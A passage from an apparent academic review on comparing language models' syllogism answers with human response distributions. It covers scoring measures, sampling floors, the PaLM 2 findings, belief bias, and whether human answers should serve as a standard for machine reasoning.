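A language model can also write a program that predicts people's answers instead of predicting them itself. Bhadra and Ragni, in *Boosting Cognitive Modelling for Human Reasoning* (2025), had OpenAI's o1-mini develop such a program for Ragni2016. It takes a person's first 40 answers and records which kind of conclusion they most often draw from each pair of moods. It then uses these habits to predict the other 24 answers. The program is easy to inspect and involves no sampling. But it ignores the order of the premises, so it treats EI1 and IE1 alike, although people answer them quite differently.

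Bhadra and Ragni report an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 49% for the best cognitive model they tested. An earlier version, from *Can ChatGPT Predict What I Think?* (2025), scored 47%. The 68% is hard to compare with the scores from CCOBRA. Their program can return more than one conclusion when a person's habits are tied, and they do not make clear how they score those cases. They also report 46% for the atmosphere theory, while Riesterer and colleagues got 25% for the same theory on the same dataset, so the two groups probably count correct predictions differently.

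### What a study should report

Other researchers can interpret or repeat a comparison only if the paper gives these details:

- **Model:** the exact version, whether it has had instruction tuning or training on human answers, and any reasoning setting.
- **Prompt:** the full text, including all nine options, any examples, and whether it says that As, Bs and Cs exist.
- **Items:** every set of terms, how the order of the options varied, and whether each problem began a new conversation.
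- **Sampling:** the temperature, the number of replies per item, the length limit, and how the researchers chose these settings.
- **Reading the answers:** the rule for finding the final answer, the treatment of replies with several conclusions, and the number of unusable or cut-off replies. Bertolazzi and colleagues show why this matters. They counted a reply as correct if it contained at least one correct conclusion, and a small model trained on syllogisms scored 93% although 74% of its replies contradicted themselves.
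- **Combining the answers:** whether the table contains every reply or one answer per item, with the raw counts for each item.
- **"Nothing follows":** how often the model gave this answer on the 27 valid and 37 invalid problems, and whether any analysis left those problems out.
- **Fitting:** which people and problems the researchers used to choose prompts, weights or temperatures, and which they kept for the final test.
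- **Human procedure:** the instructions, practice, response format and order of problems for the people in the comparison, so that readers can see where the model's task differed.

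## Measuring how close a model's answers are to people's

Once a language model has answered all 64 problems, researchers can compare the share of responses that people and the model gave to each of the nine possible answers. Several measures reduce the difference to a single number, and whether a model looks human can depend on which one is used. By the measures described below, a perfect logician can look more like people than the average participant does.

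### Four measures

Let pᵢ be the share of people who give answer i to a problem, and qᵢ the model's share. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. A distance of 0.30 means that 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the human distribution. The formula halves the sum because each changed answer lowers one share and raises another. Averaging over the 64 problems gives a distance for the whole table.

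RMSE squares the differences before averaging them, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Correlation, usually calculated over all 576 cells of the table, measures whether the model's shares tend to be high where the human shares are high. Agreement on the most common answer depends only on which answer to each problem has the largest share.

Both tables need the same categories. The 2012 table leaves some answers unclassified, so the calculations below first rescale its printed rows to add up to 100%.

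### A worked example with EA1 and AA1

The only valid conclusion for EA1 ("No A are B, all B are C") is "Some C are not A". In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's table, 98% of responses are classified and 3% are this conclusion, so its share of the classified responses is 3/98, or 3.1%. A perfect logician always gives this conclusion, so the distance between the logician's answers and people's is 1 − 0.031 = 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

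On AA1 ("All A are B, all B are C"), people are mostly right. After rescaling, 88.0% answered "All A are C", 6.5% "Some A are C" and 1.1% "Some C are A". All three are valid, and the other answers add up to 4.3%. A logician who chooses evenly among the valid answers gives each a third of the time, so the distance is

½ (|0.880 − 0.333| + |0.065 − 0.333| + |0.011 − 0.333| + 0.043) = 0.59.

A logician who always answers "All A are C" is 0.12 away from people's answers, and one who always answers "Some C are A" is 0.99 away, even though all three are perfectly accurate.

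| Problem and answer | TV | RMSE | Correlation | Same commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA1, always "Some C are not A" | 0.97 | 0.41 | −0.13 | No |
| AA1, evenly among the valid answers | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.54 | Tied |
| AA1, always "All A are C" | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Yes |
| II1, always "Some A are C" | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.87 | Yes |

The distance between a perfect logician's answers and people's therefore depends on how the logician chooses between valid conclusions. On IA4 ("Some B are A, all B are C"), people divide almost equally between "Some A are C" and "Some C are A". Choosing each half the time gives a distance of 0.10, while always choosing the first gives 0.51, so always choosing one answer isn't a reliable fix. A paper that uses a perfect logician as a baseline should state its rule for choosing, or give the smallest and largest distances that any rule could produce.

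The last row of the table shows a weakness of correlation as a measure. About a third of people answer that nothing follows from II1, but a model that never gives that answer still has a correlation of 0.87 with people's answers.

### When two different answers are nearly the same

Total variation treats any two different answers as equally far apart. If a model always answers "No C are A" to EA1, its distance from people is 0.89, even though most people gave the logically equivalent "No A are C". Merging these two conclusions before measuring reduces the distance to 0.16, but it also removes the figural effect, so both distances are worth reporting.

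Other measures account for how similar the possible answers are to each other. Wasserstein distance, for example, is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share to a similar answer counts for less than moving it to a dissimilar one. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) used both kinds of distance to compare people's and models' judgements about sports, and the two showed similar trends. Those judgements lie on a scale, so the distance between two answers is easy to define. With syllogisms, the researcher has to decide how far "Some A are C" is from "nothing follows".

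Bombach and colleagues have proposed a way to measure the distance between two answers. They describe each conclusion with four yes-or-no features: whether it is universal, whether it is affirmative, whether it runs from A to C, and whether it runs from C to A. "Nothing follows" has none of these features. The distance between two answers is the number of features on which they differ, so "Some A are not C" is one step from "nothing follows" and "All A are C" is three. They chose this measure partly because Chater and Oaksford's theory treats "some are not" conclusions as the least informative.

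This coding describes the form of answers better than their meaning, which makes comparisons with models awkward. "No A are C" is one step from "All A are C", which contradicts it whenever there are any As, but two steps from "No C are A", which means the same thing.

### Scoring the whole table

Imaginary systems help show what each measure rewards. The figures below compare five of them with the whole 2012 table. The logician always picks a valid answer. When several are valid, it picks the one people chose most often, which is the most favourable way to break ties.

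| Imaginary system | TV | RMSE | Correlation | Problems with people's commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives people's commonest answer | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 64 |
| Perfect logician | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 38 |
| Average participant | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 34 |
| Picks at random from the nine answers | 0.58 | 0.18 | Undefined | All tied |
| Answers as people do, but never "nothing follows" | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 40 |

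By total variation, the random guesser and the logician are equally far from people's answers. By RMSE, the guesser is closer than even the system that always gives people's most common answer, because spreading its answers across the options avoids large errors. Only correlation and agreement on the most common answer show that the guesser's answers contain no information about people's.

The distance in the participant's row is an average over individual people. Someone who gives answer i is at a distance of 1 − pᵢ from the human row, and a share pᵢ of people give that answer, so the average distance for a problem is 1 − Σ pᵢ². The mean over the 64 problems is 0.61. The logician does better than the participant on all four measures because individuals often give unpopular answers.

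A model that always gives the same answer to a problem can't get closer to the table than 0.47, even if it reasons as people do. Such a model behaves like a single participant, so it is fairer to compare it with individuals. Bombach and colleagues define distances between answers, which can be added up over the 64 problems to compare any two sets of answers. A researcher could use these sums to check whether a model is as close to the 100 German participants as they are to one another. Bombach and colleagues also sorted those participants into three groups, with average accuracies of 67%, 38% and 30%, so a model could resemble one group and be quite unlike the others.

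For models whose answers vary, total variation and correlation together are more informative than either alone. Studies of other tasks have found that different measures can rank models differently. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics* (2026) compared models with people in a survey experiment on affordable housing. Google's Gemma 2 had the highest correlation with the average answers of different groups of people (0.80) but an RMSE of 0.64. Microsoft's Phi had the lowest RMSE (0.38) and a correlation of 0.75. Every model's answers varied less than people's.

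*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), which used puzzles with several correct solutions, explains how a correlation can miss this lack of variety. If the model's shares are the human shares raised to some power and rescaled, the logarithms of the two sets of shares correlate perfectly. Changing the temperature of a model that answers in a single token transforms its own shares in the same way. In the same puzzles, models resembled one another more than they resembled people on every distance measure tested. Two models had the same most common solution on 54% to 68% of puzzles, compared with 43% for people and any one model.

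### How much distance comes from sampling

Two groups of people from the same population will never give exactly the same shares, so a distance of 0 is not a realistic target. For two groups of n people, the expected distance is roughly

E[TV] ≈ (1 / √(πn)) Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Suppose the true shares of three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%. The values of √(p(1 − p)) for these shares add up to 1.358. The expected distance between two groups of 139 people is then 1.358 / √(139π), or about 0.065. For two groups of 20, it is about 0.17. A model that is 0.15 from a sample of 20 people may therefore be as close to it as another sample of 20 would be.

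The floor also depends on the problem. With the 2012 shares and groups of 139, it is about 0.05 for AA1, where nearly everyone agrees, and 0.11 for EO1, where answers are widely scattered. If a researcher samples a model so often that its random error is negligible, only the human sample contributes random error, and the floor is lower by a factor of √2, which makes it 0.046 in the three-answer example.

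When only one human dataset exists, researchers can split it at random and compare the halves. Splitting 139 people leaves about 70 in each half, which raises the floor in the example from 0.065 to 0.092. A model can look as close to people as they are to one another just because the halves are small, so the samples being compared should be the same size.

The floor can change how a model's distance from people should be judged. In the housing study, Alibaba's Qwen was 0.561 from people on average, while two matched human samples were 0.098 apart, so little of Qwen's distance was sampling error. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared how people and models label the attitudes expressed in speeches. A group of models was 0.49 from the human labels, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two sets of human labels.

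### What PaLM 2 got right and wrong

Eisape and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of language models with human syllogism data. They used four sizes of PaLM 2, which they call XXS, XS, S and L. Most of their results cover only the 27 valid problems.

The two largest models were more accurate than people, who were right about 50% of the time, but the larger L was slightly less accurate than S. The problems the models got wrong were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people usually get wrong. On IE4 ("Some B are A, no B are C"), for instance, people did little better than chance and the two largest models did much better. On EA1, models of every size had very low accuracy, which could fall as size increased.

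All four models' answers correlated fairly strongly with people's, while those of a logician choosing at random among the valid answers correlated relatively weakly. S had the highest correlation even though it was more accurate than people. This is possible because its closer match to people's answers on some problems offset its greater accuracy on others.

The models also had a figural effect in the same direction as people's, but somewhat larger. The method may have exaggerated this difference in two ways. Keeping only the most common reply to each item exaggerates any preference for one direction, and any "nothing follows" answers left in the human total make the human effect look smaller without changing the models'. Comparing all the sampled replies, with "nothing follows" excluded for both people and models, would give a better estimate.

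The evidence for shared mistakes is stronger. The three problems with the most consistent human errors, including EA1, were also outliers for the PaLM 2 models. Across all 27 problems, larger models' residuals from the line relating accuracy to entropy matched the human residuals more closely than smaller models' did. Larger models were more accurate overall, but where they failed, their wrong answers tended to be consistent, as people's are.

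### Comparing the models with simulated reasoners

To interpret these patterns, Eisape and colleagues ran mReasoner, the program that simulates reasoning with mental models, at 1,296 combinations of its settings and kept the 923 versions that finished in time. They represented each version as a list of 216 numbers, giving the share of its answers that went to each of eight conclusions on each of 27 problems. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists differed most.

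One dimension accounted for 77% of the variation. It mainly reflected how often the program searched for counterexamples, and to a lesser extent how readily it replaced a refuted conclusion with a weaker one. The researchers call this dimension deliberative reasoning. Larger PaLM 2 models were closer to its deliberative end.

Deliberative versions of mReasoner are also more accurate, so this could simply mean that larger models get more problems right. Eisape and colleagues therefore set the share of every correct answer to zero, rescaled the rest and repeated the analysis. The first direction no longer correlated with accuracy, but its correlation with the search for counterexamples was still 0.6. Larger models remained nearer the deliberative end, so even their mistakes were more like those of a reasoner that checks its conclusions.

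The resemblance between these answers is not evidence that PaLM 2 searches for counterexamples. The analysis assumes that the models use the kinds of strategy mReasoner simulates. Eisape and colleagues did not test whether a simulation based on another theory would fit the same answers better.

Not all the results carried over to Meta's Llama 2 models. Their overall accuracy was close to people's, but they failed on some problems that people find easy, such as IA1 ("Some A are B, all B are C"), and solved some that people find hard. Their answers correlated with people's much less than PaLM 2's did. They had a similar figural effect, but larger versions matched the human pattern of consistent wrong answers slightly less well. After the researchers removed the correct answers, size had no significant relation to deliberative reasoning either. Eisape and colleagues call these results preliminary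 because they could not tune the procedure for Llama 2 as they had for PaLM 2.

### Does leaving out 37 problems flatter the fit?

A model that never answers "nothing follows" must be at least as far from people as the share of people who gave that answer. In the rescaled 2012 table, this minimum distance averages 0.15 on valid problems and 0.43 on invalid ones.

The imaginary system that answers exactly as people do, except that it never answers "nothing follows", shows the effect on correlation. The comparison also includes a perfect logician with favourable tie-breaking.

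| Problems | Smallest possible TV without "nothing follows" | Correlation with people: never "nothing follows" | Correlation with people: perfect logician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 valid | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 37 invalid | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| All 64 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The first system appears to match people's answers almost perfectly on the valid problems alone, but across all 64 problems it is only slightly closer to them than the logician is. If a researcher also drops "nothing follows" from the human answers and rescales the remaining eight, the system matches people exactly, and the measure no longer detects its one defect.

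The logician's correlation, by contrast, rises when the invalid problems are included. Omitting them therefore raises the correlation for the kind of model that Eisape and colleagues were testing, but not for every model. Their correlations describe how PaLM 2 chooses among conclusions when it draws one, not whether its answers to the whole task resemble people's. The paper presents the model's avoidance of "nothing follows" as an important difference. The binary method did elicit that answer, so its results should be compared with people's over all 64 problems.

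### Believable conclusions

Most syllogism experiments deliberately use neutral terms, but people's judgement of an argument can change when they already believe its conclusion. Researchers call this belief bias, or a content effect. In a classic 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and several language models on the same newly written problems. For syllogisms, they asked whether a stated conclusion was valid. People and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. People and some of the models, including GPT-3.5, paid more attention to the logic when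 the conclusion was unbelievable.

The researchers also compared accuracy item by item and found that problems that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models, even after allowing for validity and believability (t(345) = 4.98, p < 0.001). Despite the low p-value, the relationship may be weak. In an ordinary regression, this t value corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.26, so human accuracy would account for roughly 7% of the remaining variation in the models' accuracy. Because each answer was either "valid" or "invalid", the comparison can't show whether people and models would have drawn the same wrong conclusions if asked to write their own.

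Later work has found the bias in other models and tasks. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, gave older models three possible answers, including that neither a conclusion nor its negation follows. Without examples, Llama 3 70B was right on 61% of deductions with a believable general premise and 41% of those with an unbelievable one. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, 74% against 68%. Eight solved examples raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 72% to 96%, mainly by raising its accuracy on problems where the answer was "neither" from 44% to 94%.

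Asking a model to reason step by step does not always remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted models to ignore the plausibility of the statements and analyse each premise. When logic and belief conflicted, the models often wrote arguments for the verdict that belief favoured.

### How the latest results compare

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* reports that 12 of 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was below two points for the best models and reached 46.9 points for one weaker model.

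The larger figures may not measure belief, because the study counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. According to its published totals, 64 of the 82 items on which belief and logic supposedly agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they conflict. A model that called every syllogism invalid without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Separate acceptance rates for believable, unbelievable and nonsense conclusions would show which kind of bias a model has.

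Strong models now make so few mistakes on standard syllogisms that it is hard to tell whether those mistakes resemble people's. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, GPT-5 gave one wrong verdict on the ordinary-word syllogisms and the smaller GPT-5-nano gave six, too few to compare meaningfully with a human distribution. Faulty explanations were much more common, especially from GPT-5-nano, which gave a correct verdict with a correct explanation only 63% of the time. The study has no human data showing whether people make similar errors.

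Some models still do worse on the same kinds of problem that people find hard. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason* (2026) tested two models, one of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with syllogisms in words, logical notation and diagrams. Both did worse when neither the conclusion nor its denial followed, and worse still when the content was implausible. They were generally most accurate in figure 1 and least accurate in figure 4, which the study describes as consistent with human results. Checking that against the 2012 table requires knowing how the study numbers the figures. Diagrams did not reliably help the models, although they have helped people in earlier studies.

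A model's answers can also move closer to people's for reasons unrelated to human reasoning. If GPT-5 followed modern logic when choosing among nine answers, as it did in the tests by Zang and colleagues, it would choose "nothing follows" for EA1, and its distance from people on that problem would fall from 0.97 to 0.90. The distance would fall on all five problems whose validity depends on there being some Bs, by about 0.10 on average. Over the whole table, the improvement would be less than 0.01.

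When a model answers nearly every problem correctly, the length of its reasoning may still vary. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning for everyday problems that people more often got wrong. The length of its reasoning predicted human accuracy better than another model's preference between the answers did. The same test would be easy to run on the 64 syllogisms, though it would measure whether the model reasons at greater length on the ones people find harder, not whether it gives the same answers as people.

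### Testing for a bias is not the same as matching people

Many recent studies call a model's errors human-like because they fit a known human bias. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024), for example, uses NeuBAROCO, a set of English and Japanese problems that psychologists originally designed to test people. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models 383 computer-generated reasoning problems and checked whether each wrong answer was one that a particular theory of human reasoning predicts. This method can reveal systematic errors on problems that no person has attempted, but how well it identifies human-like errors depends on how accurately the theory describes human reasoning.

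Other tests treat the bias purely as a fault. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on judging syllogisms, used the formula that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If accuracy and content effect are both measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while one with 70% accuracy and no content effect scores 70. A system that imitated people perfectly would score badly, which is appropriate because the contest tests logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that translates each syllogism into formal logic and uses a theorem prover to decide whether it is valid. Such a system can score well even if researchers learn nothing from it about human reasoning.

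Eisape and colleagues use the full human distributions, so they can detect differences no one anticipated. Nighojkar and colleagues do the same for a broader set of reasoning questions, only a few of which are syllogisms. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares whole distributions of likelihood judgements. On almost every item, people's judgements were closer to other people's than the models' were. Raising the temperature brought some models closer to people, but giving them personas did not reproduce the amount of variation found among people.

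None of the recent syllogism studies discussed here compares how often a current model and people give each of the nine possible answers on all 64 problems. The PaLM 2 results therefore remain the main evidence on how closely a language model matches the distribution of human answers.

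## Limits of human answers as a standard for machine reasoning

A model that matched the 2012 response table exactly would get the syllogism EA1 wrong 97% of the time. That would be a serious fault in a program that checks legal arguments, but a success in a simulation of human reasoning. The table records how people answer, and whether a machine should answer the same way requires a separate argument.

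### From what people do to what they should do

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, argue that psychologists of reasoning often go wrong at this step. They object to the idea that thinking ought to conform to a formal system, such as logic or probability theory. The same answer can be correct under one such system and incorrect under another. Experiments can help researchers choose between theories of how people reason, but they can't show which standard people ought to meet.

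Elqayam and Evans give the work of Oaksford and Chater as one example. In their reconstruction, the argument is that people's reasoning approximates probability theory and serves them well, so probability theory is the right standard for it. This draws a conclusion about how people ought to reason from two factual premises. David Hume questioned inferences of this kind in the eighteenth century. Philosophers still disagree about whether such inferences are always fallacious, but even those who defend them accept them only under certain conditions.

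A researcher who ranks language models by how closely they match people's answers, and then calls the top one the best reasoner, makes the same unsupported inference. Elqayam and Evans would prefer psychologists to work like linguists. A grammar of African American Vernacular English has to include double negatives such as "I don't know nothing" because speakers use them, and a linguist can write that grammar without judging whether they should. The response table can likewise serve as a record of how people answer. A model that closely matches it describes those answers well, but may not reason well.

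Several critics doubt that describing how people reason can be separated so easily from judging it. Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, summarise the case against norms in three steps: judging whether people are rational means choosing between theories of what they should do, that choice is logically independent of how they reason, and psychology aims only to describe how they reason. They reject the conclusion that psychologists should avoid asking whether people are rational, and argue that concern with norms has helped the field. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) objects that reasoning is a competence, and that the idea of competence already includes a standard.

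Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2014) argue in *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* that a researcher has to know what a person was trying to do to interpret their answer. For example, a chess player who wants to lose quickly will make moves that look terrible to anyone who assumes the player is trying to win.

Only some ways of scoring a model require an answer key. Total variation and correlation compare how often people and the model give each answer. They don't need a key, so a strict descriptivist can accept them. Accuracy does need one, as does any analysis that separates the 27 valid problems from the rest or labels a popular answer a fallacy.

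### Why accuracy and human-likeness conflict

Some purposes require reproducing human mistakes. A theory of human reasoning that predicts no errors is false, and a psychologist who tests an experiment on simulated participants needs them to make the mistakes people would make. A program that teaches logic should have an explanation ready for students who answer "No A are C" to EA1, as most are likely to do.

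For these uses, greater accuracy can make a model worse. Let h be the share of people who answer a problem correctly, and a the share of the model's answers that are correct. The total variation distance between them is then at least

TV ≥ |a − h|,

because at least that much of the model's share would have to move between correct and incorrect answers to match people. On EA1, h is 0.03, so a model that is right half the time is at least 0.47 away from people, and a perfect one is about twice as far. On AI2, where 90% of people are right, the same formula rewards improvement. Going from 50% to 90% accuracy lowers the minimum distance from 0.40 to 0.

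A model that is always right differs from the human answers by at least 1 − h, the share of people who were wrong, however it chooses among the valid conclusions. Averaged over the 64 problems, this minimum is a little under 0.6 in the 2012 pool.

Models can match people more easily on measures that consider only which problems are hard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning. The model that fitted people best, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time, while people were right 71% of the time. Its accuracy still correlated with theirs at 0.89 across categories of problem, because a model can do worst on the same problems as people even if it does worse than them on every problem. A model somewhat more accurate than people could also keep the human order of difficulty, unless it made too few mistakes to show an order.

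Current models seem to be reasoning less like people. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* describes them as strong on logical form and weak on judging plausibility, the reverse of the human tendency. But a single system can say what follows from the premises and, when asked separately, estimate what share of people would give each of the nine answers. The teaching program needs both. However, a good forecast of people's answers is not evidence that the model itself reasons as people do.

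### What counts as an error

Four of the five hardest valid problems (AE2, EA1, AE4 and EA4) have a valid conclusion only if there are some Bs. Under modern logic, 22 problems are valid, and the correct answer to these four is "nothing follows". Scoring by modern logic raises people's average over all 64 problems by less than two points, but a model that always answers "nothing follows" to these four goes from 0% to 100% on them.

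Chater and Oaksford propose a larger change. They read the premises as statements about probability, so that "Some A are B" implies that an A has a better than zero chance of being a B. They also assume that A and C are related only through B: once you know whether someone is a B, learning that they are an A tells you nothing more about whether they are a C. It follows that

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A).

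On II1 ("Some A are B, some B are C"), P(B | A) and P(C | B) are both above zero. If A and C are related only through B, P(C | A) is also above zero, so "Some A are C" follows. For example, if half of architects are bankers and 40% of bankers are chefs, at least 20% of architects are chefs. In the usual counterexample, the bankers who are architects and the bankers who are chefs are different people, which violates this assumption.

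Chater and Oaksford list 31 problems with a conclusion that is valid in this sense. In the numbering used here, these are the 22 from modern logic plus II1 to II4, IO1, OI2, OO1, OO2 and OO3. The same human answers then get quite different marks:

| Problem | Correct if As, Bs and Cs exist | Correct in modern logic | Correct by probabilistic validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| II1 | 33% | 33% | 61% to 67% |
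| II4 | 61% | 61% | 26% to 39% |

(The ranges allow for the few answers that might be "Some C are A", which is also valid in this sense.) Under the probabilistic key, II1 changes from a hard problem to a fairly easy one, and II4 changes from fairly easy to hard. The key is no better than logic at explaining why people answer the two so differently, since each key gives all four II problems the same correct answer.

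Achourioti and colleagues suspect that many participants are not attempting deduction but trying to work out the situation the speaker has in mind, as listeners do in ordinary conversation. Someone who treats the premises of II1 as the start of a story may picture a person who is A, B and C, and "Some A are C" describes that picture well. Participants' complaints fit this account. Given "Some A are B, some C are B", they often object that "it doesn't tell me whether the Bs are the same or different". This objection is reasonable if they are trying to follow a story, but would be odd if they were looking for what holds in every possible case.

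Khemlani and Johnson-Laird accept that interpretation matters but find this approach incomplete. It does not explain how to distinguish errors from answers that follow a different logic. Its proponents have never published predictions for the 64 problems, so nobody can calculate the human error rate across all of them on a cooperative reading. Researchers also risk finding a charitable reading for every answer, which would leave no answers that count as errors.

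### Betting against Harry-the-Snake

Achourioti and colleagues respond by changing the task and checking whether people's answers change as the theory predicts. In their experiment, an untrustworthy character called Harry-the-Snake offers bets at a fairground on whether conclusions follow. Participants can refuse a bet, or bet against Harry if they think his conclusion doesn't follow. If they bet, they must construct a counterexample by listing individuals and saying which of the properties A, B and C each has. The setting is meant to make people argue instead of cooperate.

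In the usual task, people recognise that nothing follows on 37% of the invalid problems. Against Harry, they detected 74% of the invalid conclusions and were right on 66% of the valid problems, but they took about three times as long. The problems' order of difficulty was uncorrelated with the order in the usual task.

The rise from 37% to 74% overstates the effect. Someone who guesses whether to bet will be right half the time, but someone who guesses among nine conclusions will rarely pick "nothing follows". The participants were also highly selected students, and a comparable group did much better than the published average on the usual task. The order of difficulty changed too, and neither guessing nor greater ability would be expected to cause that.

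The counterexamples also bear on the dispute over whether the sets in a syllogism must have members. For AE2, "All B are A, no C are B", most people answer "No C are A" or "No A are C". A situation containing only one individual, who is A and C but not B, refutes both answers if "All B are A" can be true when there are no Bs. Most of the situations that participants built for problems with one "all" and one "no" premise depended on this modern reading, and would not have satisfied the premises if the researchers had required every set to have members. The answer key that best fits people's answers may therefore change with the task, so a comparison with a model is safest when the instructions specify for both whether sets can be empty.

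Researchers can also build people's usual interpretation into the answer key, so that a strictly logical answer is marked wrong. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 25 models and 313 people short stories about conditional statements. In one story, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," and the lawn is not mowed. The question is whether Paul got the money. Logic leaves this open, since he might have earned it some other way, but the target answer was "no" because listeners normally take such a promise to mean "only if". Answering that it was impossible to tell would be marked wrong. "Accuracy" in that study is therefore much closer to what other researchers call human-likeness.

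### When the average describes nobody

Suppose 100 people answer the four II problems. Sixty always conclude that some A are C, and the other 40 always answer "nothing follows". Every row of their response table shows a 60/40 split, although each person gives the same answer every time.

Now suppose a model picks an answer at random on each problem, with a 60% chance of "Some A are C". Its table is identical to the human one, and the total variation distance is 0 on every row. But its answers come from a process that none of the 100 people used:

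| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some A are C" on each problem | 60% | 60% |
| Same answer to all four problems | 100% | 16% |
| Same answer when asked the same problem again | 100% | 52% |
| "Some A are C" on the second problem, after giving it on the first | 100% | 60% |

The second figure for the model is 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or about 16%. In the other 84% of its runs, the model mixes the two answers, which no person did. The third figure is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

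A teacher can rely on the model to predict how many students in a class will get II1 wrong, but not how the marks will be spread. Each student gets either none or all of the four problems right, while the model usually gets between one and three. The model also doesn't show that 40 of the students don't need a lesson on counterexamples and that the rest badly need one.

Real people are less consistent than those in the example. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe reasoners whose strategies differed from problem to problem as well as from person to person, and individual answers contain noise. The example therefore exaggerates the problem, but the problem is real, since Bombach and colleagues found stable differences between people.

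A simple check compares answers to pairs of problems. In the invented group, the share who answer "Some A are C" to both II1 and II2 is 0.60. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The difference, 0.24, measures how strongly the answers go together. For the model, the difference is 0. To pass this test, a simulation has to assign each simulated person one type of reasoner and keep it for all 64 problems. The test needs individual records, such as those in Ragni2016 or the German data.

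### The same answers from different processes

A model could even reproduce each person's full set of answers while reasoning differently. Achourioti and colleagues describe a result by Stenning and Yule that compares two reasoners. One accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every situation that fits the premises. The other builds a single situation and draws a conclusion from it. If the second reasoner always picks the situation that requires the fewest assumptions, both reach the same valid conclusions on every syllogism, so no one could tell them apart from a table of their responses.

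Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace human-like biases in language models to three sources. Models may inherit biases from text that people wrote, or acquire them in later training from biased human raters. The third source is the architecture. Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and this can make the order of information matter whatever the training text contains.

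The figural effect is a good example because it depends on the order of terms in the premises. Some theorists have attributed the effect in people to working memory, since terms may leave it in the order they entered. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird prefer an explanation based on the meaning of the premises. PaLM 2 also shows a figural effect, and Eisape and colleagues tested versions that had no training on human preferences, so raters can't be the cause. The remaining possible causes are the training text and the architecture, and if the architecture is responsible, the resemblance to people is a coincidence.

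Better evidence would come from cases where different processes predict different answers. Morosi and colleagues' stories show how to construct such cases. Alongside the promise about the lawn, they used sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", in a story where John is not hungry. People still infer that there is pizza. The two sentences have the same grammatical form, but the target answer is "no" for the money and "yes" for the pizza, so no single rule for "if" can get both right. In the control stories, where the first half of the sentence is true, both sentences have the same target answer. Morosi and colleagues found that people drew both kinds of inference, while some models applied one interpretation throughout.

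The Harry task could do the same for syllogisms. If a model reasons as people do, asking it to dispute a conclusion should change which problems are hard for it, in the same direction as for people. Correct predictions about problems that nobody used to build or tune the model are stronger evidence than another good fit to the existing table of human answers.

People took three times as long to respond against Harry as they did in the ordinary task. This suggests that people doing the ordinary task seldom search thoroughly for counterexamples, although an early version of the mental models theory said they did. A language model's nearest equivalent to response time is the number of tokens it writes before answering. That number depends heavily on training and settings, so it is more useful for comparing problems within one model than for comparing a model with people.

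Explanations are perhaps the least reliable evidence of how a person or a language model reasons. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report that many people can say little or nothing when asked to think aloud, and a language model can give a faulty explanation for a correct answer. It is safer to ask for something a researcher can check. In one study that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe, participants solved 48 syllogisms twice, once in the normal way and once using cut-out shapes to represent individuals. Their accuracy was the same both times. With the shapes, everyone built more than one arrangement for some problems, but one person did so on only 8% of the problems and two people did so on 75%. A language model could describe its arrangements in a fixed format, and a program could then test whether each one fits the premises and refutes the conclusion.

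Even this evidence has a weakness, because building models with shapes may change how people reason. Participants gave more varied answers with the shapes than without them.

### Which people

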